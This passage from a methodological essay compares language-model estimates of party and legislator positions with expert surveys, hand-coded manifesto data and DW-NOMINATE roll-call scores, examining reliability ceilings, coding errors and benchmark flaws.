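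Treating agreement between annotators as the upper bound on a model's performance is a common mistake in machine learning. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who sorted cases into two classes by the same rule, but with a lot of randomness. They then trained a simple statistical model on the annotators' labels. On F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the annotators averaged 0.58 with each other, while the model averaged 0.67 with them because it had learned the rule without the randomness. Language models don't learn directly from expert panels, but any measure with less random error than a single panel can likewise agree with a panel more closely than two panels agree with each other.

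Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, also used 1,000 random splits to measure the reliability of their human ratings, but they did apply the Spearman-Brown correction. In one test, on 18 British manifestos, they asked models to place each sentence on a scale and averaged the answers. The best models' results correlated with expert coding at over 0.90. The expert coding had a reliability of 0.99 on economic policy across all the manifestos, but only 0.84 among the Conservative ones. Manifestos from one party differ less from one another, so the same amount of random error lowers reliability more. A ceiling therefore depends on which parties are in the test as well as on the panel. The Benoit-Laver survey covered different parties and years from most of the 235 manifestos, so the ceilings in the table are approximate.

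They also leave out any bias that all the experts share, because it appears in both halves of a panel and so counts as part of the stable score. For this reason, the title of Benoit and colleagues' summary for the journal's website, "LLMs Can Read and Locate Policy Positions from Political Texts Better Than Experts", overstates the result. A correlation with expert ratings can show that models predict those ratings about as well as another panel does, but not that they locate parties better than experts do.

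### Why the models missed on decentralisation

Random error among the experts explains very little of the low correlation on decentralisation. Benoit and colleagues found a better explanation in the manifestos, where nearly every party supports some form of decentralisation, while the experts' ratings range from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. The Manifesto Project's coders had separate categories for statements in favour and against, and also found almost no statements against it.

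Benoit and colleagues suggest that parties strategically leave out unpopular positions, and that experts in effect correct for this. A party that prefers central control has little to gain from announcing it, and can include a friendly sentence about local communities instead. An expert who has watched the party govern may know its real preference. The hand coders worked from the same texts as the models, so their coding is good evidence that the models read the documents correctly, but it can't show whether the experts are right about what the parties want.

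The lack of variety in the manifestos also made the models' scores less reliable, for the same reason that the Conservative manifestos were harder to tell apart. The correlation of 0.69 between the two runs is a rough estimate of that reliability. Combined with a reliability of 0.78 to 0.88 for the experts, it gives a ceiling of 0.73 to 0.78 on the correlation between the models and the experts, using the attenuation formula. The observed correlation of 0.49 is far below that, so most of the gap probably comes from real differences between the manifestos and the experts' views.

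Benoit and colleagues also argue that the models consistently found the same patterns, because their scores on decentralisation correlate highly with one another. Agreement was high at the scoring stage, where the three models' average scores for the same summaries correlated at about 0.86. It was lower at the reading stage, where scores based on GPT-4o's summaries correlated at only 0.50 with those based on Gemini's and 0.60 with those based on Claude's. On immigration, the corresponding figures were 0.94 and 0.95. It was evidently hard for the models to extract a position on decentralisation from texts that contained so little about it.

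### Green promises in 2024

Benoit and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on the environment, where the models rated parties as greener than the experts did. Corti and Siraj used a different method and also found that models rated parties in the 2024 European election as greener than the experts did. In June 2026, they ran the same version of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on manifestos from Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the European party families.

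Corti and Siraj followed Le Mens and Gallego and scored each of the 23,932 sentences in the text instead of asking for summaries. A manifesto's position on a subject was the average score of the sentences that a model judged to be about it. Scoring the two subjects separately revealed differences that a single green scale would have hidden. The radical right Alternative for Germany scored 1.65 out of 5 on environmental protection but only 0.29 on climate change, because it supports some local conservation but rejects climate policy.

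The correlations with the experts, both above 0.8, are similar to Benoit and colleagues' 0.82 on the environment, but with only 25 parties they are imprecise. For the rank order of parties on environmental protection, Corti and Siraj report a correlation of 0.82 with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.92, which includes both a mediocre result and one close to the limit on agreement with experts. Six of the 25 documents also had problems. The score for Italy's Lega, for example, rests on 22 sentences because its file was corrupted. Leaving out all six changed little, and the parties still came out greener than the experts had rated them.

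This gap may be partly due to how Corti and Siraj calculated positions. Sentences that don't mention the environment have no effect on the score, so a party can score as green if its manifesto has one sentence supporting clean rivers and is otherwise about motorways. An expert would probably take into account how little the manifesto says about the environment.

The questions may also differ. In the Chapel Hill waves that Benoit and colleagues used, the environmental scale measures whether a party would put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, or the reverse. Corti and Siraj's prompt covers only how far a party supports protection, and many parties support it until they have to give something up for it. If the 2024 survey kept the older wording, some of the gap would appear even if parties kept all their promises.

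Agreement among the three models only modestly predicted their accuracy. The more the models disagreed about a party, the further their average tended to be from the experts' rating, but the rank correlation was 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate change. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o judged so few sentences to be on topic. The models can also agree closely and still be far from the experts when all three read the same flattering text.

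Manifestos are an even weaker guide to salience. In *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, Benoit and Laver gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 246 manifestos, mostly the same ones as in the earlier study, and asked it to divide a fixed total of importance among the six issues. Its answers correlated with the experts' ratings at about 0.70 on immigration and the environment, but at 0.38 on Europe and 0.08 on social policy. Both the model and the Manifesto Project's codes gave economic and social policy more weight than the experts did, perhaps because parties write at length about these subjects whatever their priorities.

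Rescaling the experts' ratings to a fixed total raised the average correlation from 0.48 to 0.63. However, the paper prints the same six correlations in another table, as the results of comparing manifesto codes with the experts' ratings. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the improvement is uncertain.

### Coalition agreements as a test without experts

Benoit and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't rely on expert ratings. When parties form a coalition, they often publish a policy agreement. Most theories of coalition bargaining predict that the agreed position on any issue will lie between the positions of the member parties. Two partners at 3 and 5 on taxes, for example, should not agree on 6, because both would prefer 5. A good measure of positions should therefore place most agreements within the range of their members' positions.

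The team scored 23 coalition agreements with the method it used for the manifestos and compared the results with scores from hand-coded agreements and manifestos. The table shows the share of agreements that fell inside the range.

| Issue | Models | Hand coding |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 76% | 36% |
| Social questions | 75% | 45% |
| Immigration | 53% | 14% |
| European integration | 57% | 45% |
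| Environment | 78% | 18% |
| Decentralisation | 43% | 61% |
| All issues | 64% | 38% |

The models did better on every issue except decentralisation, where manifestos vary so little that the members' range is likely to be narrow. Benoit and colleagues don't claim that every agreement outside the range is an error. All the partners might promise something infeasible in their manifestos and then drop it from the agreement. But this would affect both methods equally.

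Meaningless scores would often pass this test. If the scores for n parties and their agreement were all random draws from the same distribution, the agreement would be equally likely to take any place in the order. It would fall outside the range only if it came first or last, so the chance of passing is (n − 1) / (n + 1), which is one in three for two parties and one in two for three. The average across the 23 coalitions, most of which had two or three members, is about 47%. The true figure is a little lower because some members' manifestos were missing.

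By this standard, the models' results on taxes, social questions and the environment are good evidence that their scores mean something. The models did only slightly better than chance on immigration and Europe, and with 23 agreements the difference could easily be luck. The hand-coded scores did worse than chance overall, and far worse on the environment, which random error alone wouldn't produce. A more likely reason is that governments and parties write different kinds of documents, so counting statements shifts the agreements in one direction relative to the manifestos.

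## Japanese and South Korean parties against manifesto codes

Attia and Chudziak used the Manifesto Project's hand-coded percentages as an answer key to test what seven models had learned about eight parties, four from Japan's 2021 election and four from South Korea's 2020 election. The models had to answer from memory, without seeing the manifestos. They were fairly good at picking the party that put most emphasis on an issue, but bad at judging how much emphasis any one party put on it. Attia and Chudziak conclude that models learn the order of parties without learning the levels of emphasis. That may be right, but manifesto codes are a poor standard for judging levels, which probably explains some of the models' errors.

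### Ranking four parties and placing one

Attia and Chudziak chose large, well-known parties, such as Japan's Liberal Democrats and South Korea's Democratic Party, because a pilot had shown that models know little about small ones. The ten issues were Manifesto Project categories, such as environmental protection and market regulation. They placed each party in one of four bands on each issue, based on the percentage of its manifesto in that category: under 1% was "not a stated priority", 1% to 5% was minor emphasis, 5% to 10% was moderate emphasis, and 10% or more was a core priority.

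They then asked two kinds of question in separate sessions. A placement question named one party and offered four levels of emphasis on an issue. A ranking question named all four parties from one country and asked which emphasized the issue most and which least. The seven models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The results below cover nine of the ten issues.

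| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Put one party in the right band | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Put one party within one band of the right one | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column is the constant-answer baseline, the score for giving the same best answer to every question. Someone who knew nothing about Asian politics could place 37.9% of the parties correctly by always answering "not a stated priority", the most common band in the key. The models did worse than this. They also fall below the baseline when near misses count as correct, because always answering "minor emphasis" would then score 80.7%. A score of about 58% is therefore good on the first task but poor on the last.

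The baseline for naming the top party is too low because it names one party for both countries, and a Japanese party can never be the right answer about South Korea. A fairer baseline would name the most frequent winner in each country, and its score can be estimated from Attia and Chudziak's figures. Each country has nine issues and four parties, with no ties for first place, so at least one party in each country must come first on three or more issues. The most frequent winner overall comes first on four of the 18 questions (22.2%). The fairer baseline would therefore be right on seven or eight questions, or 39% to 44%. The models still beat that, but by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 rather than 2.6. The result is also less certain than 117 answers would normally make it, because they cover only 18 different questions.

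The models did better at ranking the parties on the six issues where they clearly differed, naming the top party 69.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did little better than chance on the other three issues, which makes sense because all the parties fell in the same band.

Attia and Chudziak also derived a ranking from each model's placements. In the 36 cases where the placements gave a single top party, that party was correct 52.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the models ranked the parties directly. The difference could easily be due to chance. But only 24.3% of the placements behind those rankings were correct. The models had put parties in the wrong bands but kept much of their order, similar to the invented example in which a model had a correlation of 1 and no correct answers.

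When a model's placements distinguished between parties, its separate ranking named the same top party 86.2% of the time. This figure depends heavily on how the researchers extract the answers. Attia and Chudziak asked the models to end each reply with a tagged line that a program could read. When they dropped that line and had a program search the prose for the party name nearest to a superlative, agreement fell to 58.0%. In 24.6% of the replies, the program picked the same party for both the most and the least emphasis. A mismatch can therefore come from the scoring software even when the model and the reference dataset are both right.

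### Why the placements are too high

The models mostly erred by overstating how much priority parties gave to issues. They rated an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, compared with 33.7% in the answer key. Readers can calculate the share of the key's answers in each of the four bands from the published scores and baselines.

| Band | Share of manifesto | Share of the answer key |
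|---|---|---|
| Not a stated priority | Under 1% | 37.9% |
| Minor emphasis | 1% to 5% | 28.4% |
| Moderate emphasis | 5% to 10% | 14.4% |
| Core priority | 10% or more | 19.3% |

Attia and Chudziak think the models lack the information they need to place parties correctly. Journalists often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but almost nobody writes that welfare takes up 7% of a party's manifesto. A model could learn the comparison from such texts and then have to make up the percentage.

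A second possible explanation is that the models didn't know where the researchers had drawn the lines between levels of emphasis. As Attia and Chudziak describe the placement question, it offered the four levels in words, without the percentages behind them. The Manifesto Project has 56 categories, so an average category gets less than 2% of a manifesto. A category with 4% gets more than twice the average, yet the answer key classes it as minor emphasis. A model could know roughly how much a party writes about technology, reasonably call that a moderate focus, and be marked wrong.

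Attia and Chudziak repeated every question with the correct bands for all four parties at the top of the prompt, to separate missing knowledge from trouble with the scale. Placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%. This shows that the models could use the labels and that the scoring software could recognise a correct answer. It is weak evidence about what the models knew before, because they only had to copy labels they had just read. Attia and Chudziak accept that the models may have had real knowledge but failed to translate it into the four bands. A more informative test would give the models the percentage limits of each band but not the answers. If accuracy rose a lot, the wording of the labels was probably a large part of the problem.

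The scoring also penalises caution. Models were instructed to say so if they weren't confident, and Claude Sonnet declined 54.2% of the placement questions, all of which counted as not correct. It answered 15 of the remaining 33 correctly, or about 45%. This is above the 37.9% baseline, but the questions it answered may have been easier, and always giving the most common band might have scored just as well on them. Counting only answered questions raises accuracy across all seven models to 26%, so caution explains little of the overall failure.

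### Three faults in the key

The first fault is that the percentages mix emphasis with stance, because some categories count statements on only one side of an issue. The issue that Attia and Chudziak list as "Military", for example, is the category "Military: positive". A pacifist party that spent a tenth of its manifesto opposing military spending would score close to zero, because those statements belong in the opposite category. "A core priority" would be a sensible description of how much that party emphasises the military, but it would be wrong according to the answer key. The same could happen with protectionism, which also has separate categories for and against.

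The second fault is in the category "Economic Goals", which Attia and Chudziak left out of their main results. Despite its name, it is for general statements about the economy that don't fit a more specific category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The models confidently labelled it a core priority for such parties.

A 1970s manifesto extract from New Zealand's National Party shows how this works. Benoit (2012) reproduces it with the official codes in *Day 6*, a set of lecture slides. The party's promise to restore the country's "shattered economy" is coded as Economic Goals, but its promise to use the tax system to encourage economic activity is coded as Incentives, and its plans for savings accounts as Economic Orthodoxy. As the party's promises became more specific, they added less to Economic Goals. Attia and Chudziak found the problem because they checked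 the definition. A benchmark based only on category names would have counted the models' answers as ignorance.

The third fault is that small differences can move a party into another band. Suppose that 18 of a manifesto's 300 statements, or 6%, are about technology. If we treat those statements as a random sample of what the party might have written, the standard error of the percentage is:

√[p × (1 − p) / n] = √[0.06 × 0.94 / 300] = 0.014, or about 1.4 percentage points

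The 95% interval around 6% runs from roughly 3.3% to 8.7%, which includes the 5% line between minor and moderate emphasis. A party with exactly the same priorities would fall in the minor band about one time in five. A single statement can also change the category at the bottom of the scale, where three statements out of 300 (1%) count as minor emphasis and two count as no stated priority.

Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009) argue in *Treating Words as Data with Error* that manifesto scores have sampling error even though coders read the whole manifesto, because writing is partly a matter of chance. The same party with the same views could easily have produced a slightly different text. The Manifesto Project had never published error estimates for its scores, so the paper estimates the error by drawing new sets of statements at random from each coded manifesto, recalculating the scores each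 time, and measuring how much they vary. It does this for every category in more than 3,000 manifestos.

The ranking key has the same problem. If one party has 6% and its rival 4%, each in a manifesto of 300 statements, the two-point gap is barely larger than its standard error of about 1.8 points. Attia and Chudziak treat parties as tied only when their percentages are equal. Some of the models' ranking errors may therefore involve parties whose order would have been reversed with a second manifesto. This matters less on issues where the parties are far apart, which is where the models did best.

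### What happens when someone else codes the text

All these calculations assume that the coders put every statement in the right category. This is hard to check from the dataset because nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by one person. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) tested this in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* by asking trained coders to code sample texts from the Manifesto Project, then comparing the results with one another and with the project's official coding. They found misclassification to be "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

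The test, which Benoit's slides describe as an online exercise, was easier than real coding because the researchers had already divided the text into statements. Seventeen coders took the British version and 12 the New Zealand one. Coders who have to divide the text themselves can also disagree about how to do it. In a separate test, the number of statements that coders found in the same document had a standard deviation of 19. This may not matter much for the final percentages, however. When researchers recoded 15 manifestos by whole sentences, the category percentages correlated with the originals at 0.98 or more.

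The usual measure of agreement in such tests is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. With pₒ for the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ for the share expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In an example from *Day 3*, an earlier set of slides (Benoit 2011), two coders mark ten articles as having some feature or not, and they agree on six. One coder says yes to two articles and the other to four, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 of the articles. Their 60% agreement sounds respectable, but it gives a kappa of only (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.09.

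The Manifesto Project's dataset includes a reliability figure, which Benoit explains is the correlation between a coder's category percentages on a training document and those in Andrea Volkens's official coding. It measures how well the coder did in training, not errors in coding the manifesto they later worked on. It also misses errors that cancel out. If a coder labels ten welfare statements as education and ten education statements as welfare, the percentages stay the same even though 20 codes are wrong.

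Some categories are easy to confuse because the line between them is thin. In the New Zealand extract, four consecutive statements are about jobs:

| Statement | Official category | Effect on RILE |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment wastes productive effort | Productivity | None |
| The party supports full employment | Economic Goals | None |
| The party supports the dignity of labour | Labour Groups | Left |
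| The party doesn't accept unemployment as a tool of economic management | Labour Groups | Left |

A coder could easily put the second and fourth statements in the same category, and the choice has a large effect on RILE. The four statements about jobs belong to a passage of seven. Of the other three, two about inflation count as right-wing and one about consultation counts as neither left nor right. The official coding gives 100 × (2 − 2) / 7, or 0. A coder who put all four statements about jobs under Labour Groups would get 100 × (2 − 4) / 7, or about −29, while one who put them all under Economic Goals would get about +29. All three readings are plausible. Many such differences will cancel over a whole manifesto, but not if a coder always makes the same choice.

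Random mistakes also move RILE towards zero. If a coder puts a fraction m of the statements in randomly chosen categories, the expected score is (1 − m) times the correct one, because RILE has 13 categories on each side and the misplaced statements cancel on average. In one set of tests in Benoit's slides, the official score was 25.2, while the median coder's score was 5.96. Purely random mistakes would have to affect about three-quarters of the statements to cause such a drop, so many of the coders probably made the same mistakes.

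Coding mistakes may explain a little of the upward shift in Attia and Chudziak's results. If a category's correct share is p and a fraction m of statements is misplaced at random, its expected share is (1 − m) × p + m / 56. With 30% of statements misplaced, a category that should have 12% of the manifesto gets about 8.9%, and one that should have 6% gets about 4.7%. Both drop by one band. Tiny categories grow, but one that should have 0.5% reaches only about 0.9% and stays in the bottom band. A model that gave the correct shares would therefore seem to exaggerate. Real coders confuse similar categories rather than random ones, so this is only a rough guide, and coding mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 33.7% and 72.2%.

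### Can the totals be reliable if the codes aren't?

Defenders of the data reply that researchers rarely use individual codes, and instead add up hundreds of them into scores and compare many parties. McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, argue that the manifesto estimates have proved robust and valid in a wide range of research. They find that one of the two existing assessments of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. Their own method extends classical test theory, the framework behind the reliability formulas in the previous section, to estimate the reliability of the data as a whole and the error for each party system and each score.

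The two kinds of reliability do differ, because random errors partly cancel in a total. The range of parties also matters. A coding error of ten RILE points is a small problem in a dataset that runs from communists to conservatives, but a large one when comparing two centrist parties five points apart.

Resampling the statements can make the data look more reliable than they are, because it treats every code as correct. If a coder misunderstands a category, the mistake turns up in every new sample. Hanretty (2023), in *Taking measurement error seriously when comparing measures of party position*, used resampling to estimate the reliability of a left-right score from the manifesto data, and got 0.79. His analysis code divides standard deviations where his formula calls for variances, though, and the formula would give about 0.95. So chance variation in what parties write does little harm to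 left-right comparisons across the whole dataset, but this figure leaves out the coding errors that Mikhaylov and colleagues worried about.

McDonald and Budge's defence is therefore stronger for a study that compares hundreds of left-right scores than for Attia and Chudziak's benchmark. The benchmark uses single categories, which contain fewer statements, so errors are less likely to cancel out. It also compares only four parties at a time and groups the percentages into bands.

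A coder who knows which party wrote a text may make errors that all point the same way, and adding up codes doesn't remove such errors. *Party Cues Shape Political Text Coding*, an online summary of an experiment, describes how ten coders judged 200 manifesto statements about immigration. The researchers attached party names at random and left some statements without one. Coders judged statements to be more favourable to immigration when they carried a Green party's name and more hostile when they carried a radical right party's. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect.

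Coders of real manifestos normally know which party wrote them. If they use the party's reputation to interpret unclear sentences, some of that reputation ends up in a dataset that is supposed to describe only the text. A language model has learned the same reputations and may repeat them, which would raise its score against the hand coding, just as sharing an expert panel's biases would raise its score against the panel. The effect should be largest for categories with a built-in direction, and for Green and radical right parties.

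### Emphasis when the model can read the manifesto

Benoit and Laver's study of salience helps to explain the high placements, because their model was given the full manifesto. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each issue from 0 to 10 and also divide a fixed total among the issues. Economic policy had an average rating of 9.5, the environment 7.1, European integration 6.5 and immigration 4.8. Their shares of the fixed total were 32%, 13%, 8% and 6%. So even with the text available, the model gave immigration a middling rating when it received only 6% of the total. A model that uses words such as "moderate focus" in the same way would place parties too high on Attia and Chudziak's bands, whatever it knew about the manifestos.

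The two studies' results on comparisons seem to conflict. Asking Gemini which of two issues was more important to a party gave the worst results of the four methods Benoit and Laver tried. The average correlation with the experts was 0.27, compared with 0.43 for free ratings, 0.45 for a full ranking and 0.48 for the fixed total. They suspect that near-ties are the cause, because an issue with 20% beats one with 19% just as decisively as it beats one with 1%. But they compared issues within a party, while Attia and Chudziak compared parties on one issue. Newspapers probably contain many more comparisons of the second kind. Comparisons are also less necessary when a model can read the manifesto.

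Benoit and Laver compared the fixed-total answers with both expert ratings and manifesto codes. The comparison with expert ratings covers 143 to 205 manifestos, depending on the issue, and the comparison with manifesto codes covers 63.

| Issue | Correlation with experts | Correlation with manifesto codes |
|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Social policy | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Environment | 0.71 | 0.87 |
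| Immigration | 0.70 | No figure |
| European integration | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Decentralisation | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The model agreed somewhat better with the codes than with the experts on four of the five issues that have both figures, as we would expect if the model and the coders both measure how much a party writes about an issue. The comparison is rough because the two columns cover different sets of manifestos.

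The failure on social policy probably arose because the definition doesn't match the codes. Benoit and Laver's definition includes welfare, health care and education. The manifesto codes they grouped under the same heading include peace, the military, law and order, and traditional morality, while the welfare codes are under economic policy. A model that followed the definition perfectly could still have had a correlation near zero with those codes. Attia and Chudziak's trouble with Economic Goals had a similar cause.

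Benoit and Laver advise against asking a model about a party's priorities without giving it a document, because nobody can trace the answers to their evidence, even though they are usually plausible. This is good advice for researchers who want data on parties, but it doesn't rule out recall tests, which are meant to show what a model outputs without a document. It does mean that errors in these tests are harder to explain, because when a model places a party too high, researchers have no passage to reread to see what went wrong.

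### Models that pull parties towards the centre

Models can also do the coding themselves. In *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models sort statements from German, British and American manifestos into the Manifesto Project's categories, and calculated RILE from the results. They report that the models rated left-wing and right-wing manifestos as 73.64% less extreme than they are, and conclude that models can't replace human coders in the near future. The models were already old in 2025. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, correlated with the hand-coded scores at 0.86 across 84 manifestos.

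The 73.64% figure is a misreading of the regressions. In a working version from 2024, Caliskan and colleagues explain that they predicted the hand-coded score from the model's score and averaged the slopes, which came to 1.7364. Ignoring the constant term, a slope of 1.74 means that a model score of 10 corresponds to a hand-coded score of about 17.4, so the model's score is about 42% smaller. A reduction of 73.64% would need a slope of about 3.8. Noise in the models' scores also lowers the slope, so the true compression may be somewhat greater than 42%. For GPT-3.5, the slope and the correlation together imply that the model's scores were about half as spread out as the hand-coded ones.

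The compression is real, but it could come from coding errors rather than a tendency to treat parties as moderate. Random errors pull RILE towards zero, whether a model or a person makes them. The models also had a harder task than the human coders because they received each statement on its own, while the coders could read what came before it. Caliskan and colleagues note that the models therefore tended to give no category to statements that made sense only in context. These statements still count in RILE's denominator, so each one moves the score closer to zero.

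They also give examples where the hand coding looks doubtful. The coders gave no category to the sentence "We have cut Income Tax for over 26 million people", and they put a sentence about missing a target for net migration under negative mentions of the European Union. In another example, a German party promises to fight high unemployment in southern and western Europe. The coder chose Labour Groups and the model chose Economic Goals. The official New Zealand coding uses both categories for statements about unemployment, so it's hard to say that the model was wrong. But only the coder's choice moves the party to the left, so the model's score for a left-wing party is more moderate.

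The formula may have added to the gap. The working version lists 16 left-wing categories instead of RILE's usual 13, and puts "Freedom and Human Rights" on both the left and the right. If Caliskan and colleagues used that list for the models and took the published RILE for the human coders, the two scores would have differed even if the models and the coders had assigned identical codes.

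## United States senators against roll-call scores

Roll-call scores avoid the errors coders make when they misfile a statement or misread a category, but they rely on an assumption about why legislators vote as they do. That assumption fails for some of the best-known members of Congress. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* when they compared ChatGPT's answers about United States senators with DW-NOMINATE. Their paper also contains the original version of the pairwise method that Wu later applied to federal agencies.

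### Comparing senators two at a time

The study covered all 5,151 pairs of the 102 people who served in the 2019–2021 Senate. For each pair, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) received the two senators' names, parties and states, and had to pick the more liberal one "based on past voting records and statements". When both were Republicans, it had to pick the more conservative one instead, because it often replied that neither was liberal. A second prompt extracted the chosen name from the answer.

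Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs because it gave incomplete or inconsistent lists when they asked it to rank the whole Senate. Asking for numerical scores can also work. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2024) had GPT-3.5 score the senators of 2015–2017 directly, and the scores correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE.

As in Wu's later study, the Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a scale on which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of picking one senator over the other. Suppose that a model compares three invented senators 20 times per pair:

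| Pair | Picked as more conservative | Odds | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 15 times, B 5 times | 3 | 1.10 |
| B and C | B 15 times, C 5 times | 3 | 1.10 |
| A and C | A 18 times, C 2 times | 9 | 2.20 |

If C's score is 0, B's is 1.10 and A's is 2.20. These scores fit the answers exactly because the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9). If the model had picked A over C only 12 times, no scores could fit all the answers exactly, and the software would choose the scores that make the answers most probable. Wu and colleagues compared each pair three times and counted a tie as half a win for each senator.

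Wu and colleagues argue that their method gives meaningful distances between senators as well as an order, but this is doubtful, because a gap on the scale reflects how consistently the model picks one senator over another, not how much their politics differ. If a model ranked A over B over C every time, the standard calculation would make the gaps infinite. The researchers used a bias-reduced version, which keeps them finite. ChatGPT was very consistent, as the scales from the three rounds correlated with one another at 0.997 or more. The order of the senators is therefore probably more trustworthy than the spacing.

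### How much of the correlation is just party?

Across all senators, ChatGPT's scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967. Among Democrats the correlation was 0.838, and among Republicans only 0.649.

The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two parties are so far apart. Suppose that two equally large parties have averages six points apart, and that the standard deviation within each party is one point. A model that knew nothing except each senator's party, and gave everyone in a party the same score, would correlate with the true positions at:

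√[3² / (3² + 1²)] = 0.95

The correlations within each party are therefore a much better test of what the model knows about individual senators. Among Republicans the correlation is 0.649, so ChatGPT's scale shares only about 42% of its variation with DW-NOMINATE (0.649 squared).

*Building an Archetype* (Chumacero, 2026) found a similar problem in 4,609 votes from Chile's 2021–2022 Constitutional Convention. Measuring how often each member voted with the most extreme members on either side was enough to recover the left-right order very well. A high correlation with the main dimension is therefore easy to achieve when a chamber is divided into two camps.

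Newer models do better with pairwise comparison, at least on European parties. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports an average correlation with expert ratings of 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.772 for GPT-3.5 in the original study. This doesn't show whether newer models would also match DW-NOMINATE more closely on Republican senators. If DW-NOMINATE is wrong about some of them, a better model might match it less closely.

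### How DW-NOMINATE places a legislator

Political scientists call a legislator's point on the DW-NOMINATE map an ideal point, and the model makes a vote for the nearer outcome more likely. Let dY be the distance from the legislator's ideal point to the Yes outcome, and dN the distance to the No outcome. In one dimension, and with the scaling of distances left out, the probability of a Yes vote is:

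P(Yes) = Φ(β × [exp(−dY² / 2) − exp(−dN² / 2)])

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly distance affects the vote. The full version has two dimensions and gives the second its own weight.

Suppose that β is 5 and that a bill would move policy from 0.4 to −0.4 on a left-right scale. A legislator at −0.4 votes Yes with a probability of 91%. The probability is 50% for a legislator at 0, who is halfway between the two outcomes, and 36% for one at 0.1, who is slightly closer to the current policy.

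Nobody knows the ideal points or the outcomes in advance, so the software starts from a guess. It calculates the probability of each vote that members cast and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood. It then adjusts the legislators' positions and the outcomes in turn until the likelihood stops rising. The software analyzes votes from many Congresses together, using members who served in several of them to link the scales.

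In 2009, Royce Carroll and colleagues used a parametric bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of these scores. The computer uses the estimated positions and the model's probabilities to simulate a new set of votes, then estimates all the positions again. After many repetitions, the spread of a legislator's estimates gives a standard error. But the simulated legislators always vote as the model predicts, apart from random noise. If real legislators vote for reasons that the model leaves out, their scores can be badly wrong and still have small standard errors.

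### Voting No from the left

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, supports a Green New Deal and abolishing the federal immigration enforcement agency, but DW-NOMINATE places her near the middle of the Democrats who entered the House in 2019. On the Voteview website, Jeffrey Lewis explains that a few votes are responsible. The table shows how she and three other new Democrats voted on two of them.

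| Vote in 2019 | Ocasio-Cortez | Omar and Tlaib | Underwood | Republicans | Probability of Ocasio-Cortez's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government funding | No | Yes | Yes | No, except ten | 0.3% |
| Emergency border funding | No | No | Yes | No, except three | 18.1% |

Ocasio-Cortez was the only Democrat to vote against the first bill. People who follow Congress see such votes as protests from the left, but DW-NOMINATE uses only the list of names on each side. When a Democrat votes No with nearly every Republican, the software moves her score to the right.

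A few votes can outweigh hundreds of others because most votes hardly distinguish a left-wing Democrat from a moderate one. Suppose a member casts 500 party-line votes and three lone protest votes. The model gives each party-line vote a probability of 0.999 at the left end of the scale and 0.998 at a moderate position. Moving her to the moderate position multiplies the combined likelihood of those 500 votes by about 0.6. If the same move raises the probability of each protest vote from 0.001 to 0.01, it multiplies the combined likelihood of those three by 1,000. Her full record is therefore about 600 times as likely at the moderate position, even though she almost always voted with the left wing of her party.

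Lone protests have the largest effect. When many left-wing Democrats join the Republicans, the vote doesn't appear to separate liberals from conservatives, so the software gives it little weight. Four defectors were still few enough to matter on the border funding bill. Lewis (2026) reports in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, an updated version of a 2019 post, that the new votes on border funding also moved Ilhan Omar, Rashida Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley towards the centre. Lewis expected all four to drift back to the left as Congress held more votes that divided progressives from other Democrats. But in the January 2026 ranking of 58 new Democrats from 2019–2021, Pressley is only the 17th most liberal, Ocasio-Cortez 29th, Omar 33rd and Tlaib 34th.

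Researchers still measure extremism by distance from the centre of DW-NOMINATE. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026), for example, finds that members further from the centre use less evidence-based language. A few misplaced progressives probably don't change that result much, but they matter more in a test of what a language model knows about famous politicians.

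### Does reputation beat the voting record?

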